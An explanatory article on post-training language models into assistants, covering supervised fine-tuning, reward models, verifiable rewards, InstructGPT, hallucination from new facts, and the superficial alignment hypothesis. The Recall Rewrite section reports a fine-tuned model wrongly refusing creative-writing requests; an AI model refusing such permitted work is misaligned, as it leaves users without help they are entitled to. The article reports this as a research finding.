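# How example conversations, human ratings and automated tests turn a language model into an assistant

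## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Developers build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training*, which covers everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stops when it has finished.

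Post-training uses example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and automatic checks of whether an attempt at a task succeeded. All three change the model in the same way, through small adjustments to its internal numbers.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

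The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it that training adjusts. Suppose a training document contains the words "boil the egg for seven minutes", and after "seven" the model gives "minutes" a probability of 0.2. The training software computes a *loss*, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8 the loss would be about 0.22, and at certainty it would be zero. The software then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and how steeply. These slopes make up the *gradient*. In a *gradient update*, the software moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

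Each update changes the model very little, but pretraining makes a great many of them. It typically uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The loss measures only how well the model predicts what comes next in existing text, not whether it answers questions or is helpful.

### What a base model does with a question

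A base model could continue the question "How do I boil an egg?" in several ways, because the question could appear in different places on the web. In a list of cookery questions, the most likely continuation is another question, about poaching eggs or how long they keep. If it is the title of a forum thread, a username and a date follow, and perhaps some replies that disagree about starting in cold water. If it heads a recipe, the continuation is the instructions the person wanted. The model gives each continuation some probability, and sampling picks one.

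Real base models behave this way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It continued with George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what look like scraps of encyclopedia entries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more story requests. When asked a question about a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

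A model counts as a base model because of how it was trained, even if it can answer questions. Early users of GPT-3 got answers by writing a few questions with their answers, then a new question and the start of an answer line, so that an answer was the natural continuation. This is called few-shot prompting. Base models have also become harder to tell from assistants by their behaviour, since, as Lambert remarks, better data mixtures and extra training at the end of pretraining have made them more flexible. A recent base model may handle the egg question quite well.

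### Marking who is speaking

A *chat template* makes the few-shot trick permanent. Software wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the turn begins and ends. There are usually three roles: the system, which holds the developer's standing instructions; the user; and the assistant. The model receives the egg question as a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there. When it produces the closing marker, the software stops generating text and waits for the user.

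An assistant is therefore still a text predictor. It continues a transcript in which the next speaker happens to be an assistant.

The role markers do nothing useful until the model has trained on them. In an exercise from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online RLHF Book, readers train a base model of about a billion weights on example conversations and print its answers along the way. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

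### What each signal carries

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. (At the level of single tokens, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.) The term is useful because every kind of post-training changes these probabilities, making some answers more likely and, since probabilities sum to one, others less likely.

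Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. If somebody writes "Lower the egg into boiling water, wait eight minutes, then cool it under the tap", training raises the probability of each of those tokens in turn. Examples provide more information than ratings or automated tests, because they supply a target at every position and can contain answers that the model would never have produced. But an example contains no comparison between answers. It doesn't show that the eight minutes are essential and the tap is optional, or which other answers would have been equally good and which would have been dangerous.

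People rate answers that already exist, usually ones the model itself wrote, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Developers usually do this with a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. In a *comparison*, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. This gives at most one bit of information, and doesn't show how much better the answer is, why it is better, or whether either answer is any good. A *thumbs rating* approves or disapproves of a single answer. Unlike an example, a rating can count against an answer, so it gives the model evidence about what to avoid. But ratings are opinions, and a rater who doesn't know how long to boil an egg may prefer the more confident answer even if it gives the wrong time. Raters also disagree. Those who supplied training data to Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one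 another about 73% of the time.

The third signal comes from a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, a grader compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The result is again at most one bit of information, but it doesn't depend on a rater's taste. It doesn't explain why an attempt failed, and anything the program doesn't check has no effect on it. For example, a program could check that an answer about boiling eggs contains a number of minutes between six and twelve, but then the bare reply "8" would pass, and so would eight minutes in a microwave. Unlike a person, a simple test can't recognise clear instructions for a nervous cook.

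### Learning from a score

Example conversations give the model text to learn from, but ratings and checks only score text, so in reinforcement learning the model has to write the text itself. It samples an answer to a prompt, a rating model or a checking program scores the answer, and a gradient update makes the answer more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. A good score is usually one above the average. For example, if the model makes four attempts at a sum and only one is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and the update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion. The updated model then makes new attempts and the loop repeats. Each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. In the basic version, the score applies to the whole rollout,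 so if a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, the update reinforces those too.

This is the clearest case of *on-policy* training, which updates the model on text generated by its current version. *Off-policy* training uses text from human writers, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around this difference. Off-policy text can show the model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, while on-policy training improves how it handles the situations its own answers lead to.

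Under the strict definition, an answer that the model wrote a thousand updates ago is off-policy. Lambert notes that work on human preferences often uses a looser definition, which counts as on-policy anything sampled from the version of the model that entered the current training stage. The distinction between online and offline data is separate and concerns whether the data keeps arriving or is fixed in advance. For example, a live stream of answers from a stronger model is online but off-policy.

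Repeated updates can change a model a lot, and developers want to measure how much. The usual measure is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). To estimate it, developers draw many answers from the new model, work out how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the old one, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If the two models give identical probabilities, the result is zero. If the old model split its probability evenly between a cold-water and a boiling-water method, and the new one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two models' roles gives about 0.51. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it "KL distance".

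In reinforcement learning on ratings, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the score. This *KL penalty* is largest for answers to which the old model gave very low probability, so the new model is less likely to drift into strange text that happens to score well.

### InstructGPT

Training on human comparisons predates modern chatbots. In 2017 researchers used people's choices between short clips to train programs that played Atari games, and in 2019 others applied the idea to language models. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method that became standard, using it to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

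1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had 12,725 training prompts, most of them also written by the contractors, since few customers were then sending GPT-3 plain instructions.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on them.
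3. The model from the first step answered 31,144 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first step's model. People rated nothing in this step.

The first step is off-policy and the third is on-policy.

InstructGPT drew attention because raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-weight version to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. The test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which might have favoured the tuned models, so the researchers also tested prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and found much the same result. A separate group of raters,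 who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

The raters judged which answer better served the request, so their preference for the small model does not show that it had more knowledge than the large one. A page of further questions is a poor answer, however much knowledge the model has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argued that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument rests only on how little compute and data the process used, and developers have since used far more for post-training. InstructGPT also made plain mistakes. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories.

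The term *instruction tuning* can be confusing because it has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is only the first step, supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers. In the broad sense, it is the whole process of making a model follow instructions, which is why developers label a model "Instruct" after it has gone through every stage. Whether a claim is true can depend on which sense is meant. For example, "Instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023. In the broad sense, it rules out almost nothing, because the term already includes training on human ratings. In the narrow sense, it means that developers can skip that training, and Lambert thinks the evidence has gone clearly against this.

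InstructGPT's recipe used examples and ratings but no automatic checks, which became a major third signal only later. The Allen Institute for AI named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, when it introduced Tülu 3, an openly documented model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular in 2025 with R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to Lambert, developers have since used more computing power for every stage of post-training, with a growing share going to RLVR.

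## Training on example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text and with only some of the tokens counting. Developers lay each conversation out with a chat template, and a *mask* gives every token a 1 or a 0. The loss for one example is

loss = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

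where yₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it after all the earlier tokens, and mₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for everything else.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the example answer is "Eight minutes." followed by the marker that closes the turn. If the model gives "Eight" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. "Minutes" at 0.5 adds 0.69, the full stop at 0.9 adds 0.11, and the closing marker at 0.5 adds 0.69, for a total of 3.10. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.045, whose negative logarithm is also 3.10, so lowering the loss is the same as making the whole answer more likely. Many training programs divide the total by the number of counted tokens, here four, which gives 0.78.

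The loss excludes the user's question, but the model still uses the question to predict the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for this exclusion, called masking: predicting prompts wastes part of the gradient, and the model may memorise them. The loss must include the marker that ends the answer, or the model would get no training in when to stop.

The mask also determines which speaker the model imitates. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reversed it to produce simulated users, training models on the user's side of WildChat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These models also needed a special token for ending the conversation, because people eventually stop asking, while an assistant always replies.

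### Conversations with several turns

A longer conversation becomes one sequence containing the developer's standing instructions followed by the questions and answers in order, each between its markers. The RLHF Book describes two common masks, one that trains the model on every assistant turn and one that trains it only on the final answer, with the earlier ones as context. With a final-answer mask, developers can still use every answer in a five-answer conversation by cutting it into five examples, each ending at a different answer.

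The choice matters most for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Chat software usually discards the reasoning once the answer is finished. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains that later turns therefore contain the earlier answers without their reasoning. So the first answer's reasoning must be present when the model trains on that answer but absent when it trains on the next one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, trained on the same data mix. For the version that answers directly, the developers counted every assistant turn. For the reasoning version, they counted only the last turn and its reasoning, and turned each conversation into up to five examples.

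Many examples now show an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a code runner. The transcript then includes whatever the tools returned. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) sets the mask to 1 for the model's reasoning and tool calls and to 0 for the tools' output. Otherwise the model would learn to invent search results. Masking can exclude a large share of the tokens. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents how a team at Amazon post-trained a public base model with 106 billion weights. The team's examples contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count toward the loss.

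### Where the examples come from

InstructGPT used answers written by contractors, an early but expensive source of examples. Human-written sets were still competitive soon after ChatGPT's release, when, according to the RLHF Book, sets as small as the 10,000 examples of No Robots gave state-of-the-art results. Existing research data was a cheaper source. Around 2021, projects such as FLAN rewrote older language tasks as instructions. For example, a film review labelled "positive" became a request to judge the review, with the label as the answer. This produced a great many examples, but the answers were often a word or two long, and few users ask for answers that short.

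Most example answers now come from other models. Training a model (the *student*) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the *teacher*) is called *distillation*. The prompts and answers can then come from different sources. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the developers took prompts from real users in WildChat and replaced existing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in their datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1. Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets, many of which already contained answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and commissioned no human writing.

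Public data reused for training may contain questions from the tests that developers later use to measure the model. Chang and colleagues searched for phrases that overlapped with such tests and removed 4,187 examples. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with a single test of command-line skills, and all 3,321 came from one synthetic dataset.

A model can also generate its own training examples. In *rejection sampling*, developers sample several attempts from the model, keep those that pass a check, and train it on them. This makes SFT partly on-policy and doesn't require a stronger model.

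Example sets have grown about a thousandfold since InstructGPT's 12,725 prompts. The RLHF Book says around a million prompts are needed for an excellent starting point, with quickly diminishing returns after that, but recent developers have used far more. Rufus-Air used 9.01 million examples. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 12.5 million in the first of several supervised fine-tuning stages, and *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, reports 22.2 million, with 40.8 billion tokens. A quarter of the Jais mixture repeats data from an earlier training phase. About half of the answer tokens in the pool the Jais developers drew from were written reasoning. These sets are still small next to pretraining data. The Rufus-Air team trained on its examples three times, for a total of about 81 billion counted tokens, which is less than 2% of even a 5-trillion-token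 pretraining run.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss includes no examples of bad answers, so tokens other than the example's lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient update then lowers every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the example says to boil an egg for "eight" minutes, and the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.5, "seven" 0.3 and "two" 0.05. The update pushes the score for "seven" down six times as hard as the score for "two", even though seven minutes makes a good egg and two minutes leaves it nearly raw.

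*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning exact by writing both as one formula that gives each piece of text a weight. The weight is always 1 in SFT, whereas in reinforcement learning it is the attempt's score relative to the average, which can be negative.

The loss also gives every counted token equal weight. In the position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that grammar and stock phrases therefore account for most of the gradient and outweigh the few tokens on which a piece of reasoning depends. This argument needs some care, because the push a token gets is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. A token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while a token at 0.2 gets 0.8, so easy tokens like the first can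 dominate only if they outnumber hard ones like the second by more than eighty to one.

A more basic difficulty, I think it is fair to say of any such loss, is that surprise and importance are different things.

If the author writes "Pop the egg in" where the model predicted "Put", that word adds as much to the loss as an equally improbable number of minutes. Long examples also count more than short ones. In Rufus-Air, mathematics and multi-step coding make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the counted tokens.

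### Slips that compound

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's own preceding text, even where it would have written something different. In use, it continues from its own output. If it makes a mistake in the third step of a task, it starts the fourth from a situation that never arose in the example. Shen and colleagues argue that a model trained this way never learns to recover from mistakes, because every earlier step in its examples was right.

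This matters more for long tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and after a slip gets every remaining step wrong. On average, it will get about 0.5 steps wrong in a ten-step task and about 2 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it could recover at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Failing to recover is the worst case that Li and colleagues describe, in which an imitator's errors grow with the square of the task's length. In practice, slips are often harmless, and a base model has read plenty of text in which people correct themselves.

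They tested a 2011 remedy called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains the student in the situations it will actually face. At each turn of a task, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, and the student trains on that action with the ordinary SFT loss.

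Li and colleagues trained students with 4 and 8 billion weights on 2,338 software-repair tasks, using a teacher with 30 billion weights. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest rival method, which also trained on situations the student had reached. Plain SFT did worse than that rival. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the smaller student led by only one task.

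Other developers include mistakes in the example data. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a preliminary model to find the decisions in failed attempts that were most likely to cause failure, and builds examples from those decisions. *LLM4Cov* (2026) applies the idea to writing testbenches, programs that exercise a design to find its faults. It pairs a model's weak drafts with the revisions that improved them most, so that the examples show how to improve a poor draft.

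### Examples that state facts the model does not know

Suppose a contractor looks up an obscure Victorian cook and writes that she was born in 1841. The base model has no record of her and gives "1841" a probability of 0.01, so the loss on that token is 4.61. Training can reduce this loss by storing the year for this one cook. It can also make the model more likely to state a specific year whenever someone asks about an obscure person, including people whose birth years it has never seen. Because the example gives a year, training also lowers any probability the model had given to "I don't know". The contractor checked the year, but the loss would be the same if they had guessed it.

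The result is *hallucination*, in which a model presents false statements as fact. Examples that cause this are common in distillation, because a stronger teacher model's answers often contain information the student model hasn't learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with short factual questions. They asked a model each question many times, with varying few-shot prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had already known. Stopping training early prevented many of these mistakes, as did replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews work which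 found that when fine-tuned models are asked unfamiliar questions, their answers imitate the unfamiliar examples from training.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used ordinary assistant data instead of quiz questions. They took 3,468 English prompts with crowd-written answers, broke the answers into single claims, and tried to remove whatever the base model didn't know. They compared two new methods with two older ones. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights.

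- *Evidence Rewrite* starts from the base model's own answer to a factual prompt. A checking program compares each claim with Wikipedia, and a second model writes a new answer from the supported claims.
- *Recall Rewrite* starts from the human answer. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that agrees with it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims survived.
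- FLAME, an older method, trains on the base model's own answers to factual prompts without checking them.
- UNIT-cut, also older, deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.

The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. A second test, WildHalu, covered 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

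| Training answers | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% |

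Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, largely by making the model say less. The model refused to write half of the biographies. Judging from the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but about 2,500 supported claims were lost too. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. UNIT-cut gave a smaller improvement but lost almost nothing. FLAME did not help. It trained on a base model's own answers without checking them, and those answers contain the model's errors.

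The comparison between methods changes several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept the prompts and the numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed, and varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. With all claims known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, and there were 214 refusals. With half known, 39.5% were supported, with 13 refusals, and with none known, 39.1% were supported, with 4 refusals. The half-and-half mixture therefore did about as much harm as the one with no known claims, and it almost cancelled the effect of the 302 example refusals. However, the answers with more known claims also contained more claims overall.

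The method also had drawbacks. On a benchmark of questions that were partly unanswerable, the Recall Rewrite model refused more of the unanswerable ones than the standard model did (79% against 51% in one part), but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which needed little factual knowledge. Its average over four general tests fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. With a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised the share of biography claims that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3%. Both models are small, the example set is tiny by current standards, and each question in both factual tests is about one named subject. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for admitting ignorance, as discussed under graded tasks.

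In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, in which new facts damage the storage of old ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it had known fell about 15 points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

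To find the cause, they invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million coded ones lowered it by at most 4. The two kinds should have done equal harm if the model were only copying the habit of answering without knowledge. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently makes the model more likely to place Milan there too.

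Their remedy, *self-distillation*, adds a KL-divergence penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot of itself. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the copied habit. Kaplan and colleagues scored their models only on facts the base model had known, so they could not detect bluffing about things it had never known. Many of the people in the biography test are so obscure that the base model may never have known about them. Forgetting also doesn't obviously explain why refusals fell from 214 to 13 when the number of example refusals stayed the same.

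## Do example conversations teach anything new?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, though slowly and at some cost to the facts it already had. Whether example conversations teach it anything else is an older dispute. According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, they mostly don't. ("Alignment" here means post-training in general.) The argument runs:

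1. A model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. A small set of examples is enough to turn it into a good assistant.
3. So the examples mainly teach it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

Zhou and colleagues derived the claim about small sets from the other two claims, as a prediction they could test. Their reasoning has a gap. A small set of examples can't hold much knowledge, but it could still change things other than format, such as the model's opinions or how it treats people.

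### A thousand examples, or three

To test the prediction, Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, without human ratings. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for story writing, took 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The workers judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human ratings, on 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

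LIMA's training set contained only single-turn conversations, yet the model could hold longer ones, and adding 30 multi-turn dialogues made it much better at this. With 13 training examples of how to handle harmful requests, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, with its base model. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model the text before each token and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts usually came where the two models agreed.

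Lin and colleagues then prompted the base models, without further training, using general instructions and three carefully styled examples. On their test of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, the tuned versions of the same base models.

The token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary. The tuned model begins "I'm sorry", where the base model would have begun "First". After "I'm sorry, but I can't", the two models may agree on every remaining word. Tuning would then have changed only a token or two by this count, even though it turned the whole answer from instructions into a refusal.

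### More examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat is the easy case. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising roughly as a power law, in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score.

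Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept decreasing as the training set grew.

One experiment also casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues measured success. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. A model can win such comparisons through style alone, and they make up most of LIMA's evidence.

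Their argument about knowledge is less convincing. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, and taught them both to the base model and to a version first trained on multi-step questions. The trained version then scored higher, with 81% against 65% on direct questions and 55% against 37% on questions needing a second step. However, it had also started higher, at 32% against 8% and 27% against 12%. The base model therefore gained more on direct questions (57 points against 49) and almost as much on the harder ones (25 against 28). The earlier training made a clearer difference when the researchers put the news item in the prompt instead. The trained version then gained 44 points on the harder questions, while the base model gained 22. The trained version had become better at using facts in the prompt, which is an ability and not a format, but the experiment gives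 little reason to think it had become better at storing facts.

### How short a program will do?

Part of the disagreement is about words. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", so critics could reasonably take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples give all the performance available. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The *task complexity* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

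C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which P, given θ, scores at least δ

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would need a very long program if written from scratch, but only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs in three ways:

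- a prompt containing instructions or worked examples;
- a set of training examples, with code that fine-tunes the model on them before it answers;
- an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights to attach to the model.

They counted the script and the prompt, examples or adapter toward the length, but not the model or standard software libraries. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so text to which the model already assigns a high probability takes few bits. An answer with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is the fine-tuning loss in different units. The egg answer from the previous section, with a probability of 0.045, would need about 4.5 bits.

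They tried this with three open base models that had trained on terabytes of text: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, English-to-French translation and following precise instructions. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, brought the larger Olmo model to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 499 bytes raised the smaller Olmo model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

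The researchers also compared the same models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 625 kilobytes long. SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model. Post-training therefore made the program needed hundreds of times shorter for Olmo 3 7B and millions of times shorter for SmolLM3. Part of this reduction may be due to familiarity, since both models' post-training data included practice material for the mathematics and instruction tests.

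Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by noting that their definition includes the target score, so the same task can need only a short program to reach 72% but a long one to reach 95%. They also reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted as superficial only what a model can do after changes to its final output layer, and found that reasoning needed more. Retraining that layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and it's hard to see why superficial changes should all be in the last layer.

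For many useful tasks, a pretrained model needs very little added information to do well. This strong result fits the evidence from LIMA and from prompting. In mathematics, however, a few examples don't give all the performance available. Developers may also still need a lot of data, because the measure counts only the size of the finished program and not the work of finding it. For example, an adapter of a few kilobytes might have taken a million examples to train.

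Nor does it mean that the added information concerns only format. One bit is enough to choose between supporting a policy and opposing it.

### Where a model's opinions come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. They prepared 550 questions without a purely factual answer from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They saved copies of each model as it trained and had every copy answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

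They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, on two popular datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 examples from real conversations, and Alpaca provided about 47,000 written by an OpenAI model. People use both datasets to teach general instruction following, not opinions.

The two datasets nevertheless quickly produced different opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of this change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, where 72.3% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

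Staying neutral could itself count as a format, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. WildChat offers some support for this, since 62% of a sample of its neutral examples were refusals of some kind. But this doesn't explain the effect of Alpaca, which moved the model towards one side of the question.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO (reinforcement learning on a reward model), DPO (which learns from the comparisons directly) and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). They describe the resulting changes in opinion as minimal, but some were larger than that suggests. With UltraFeedback, DPO raised support by at most 0.07 on the three topics they tabulate, while PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.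 None of this training reversed the opinions the examples had set.

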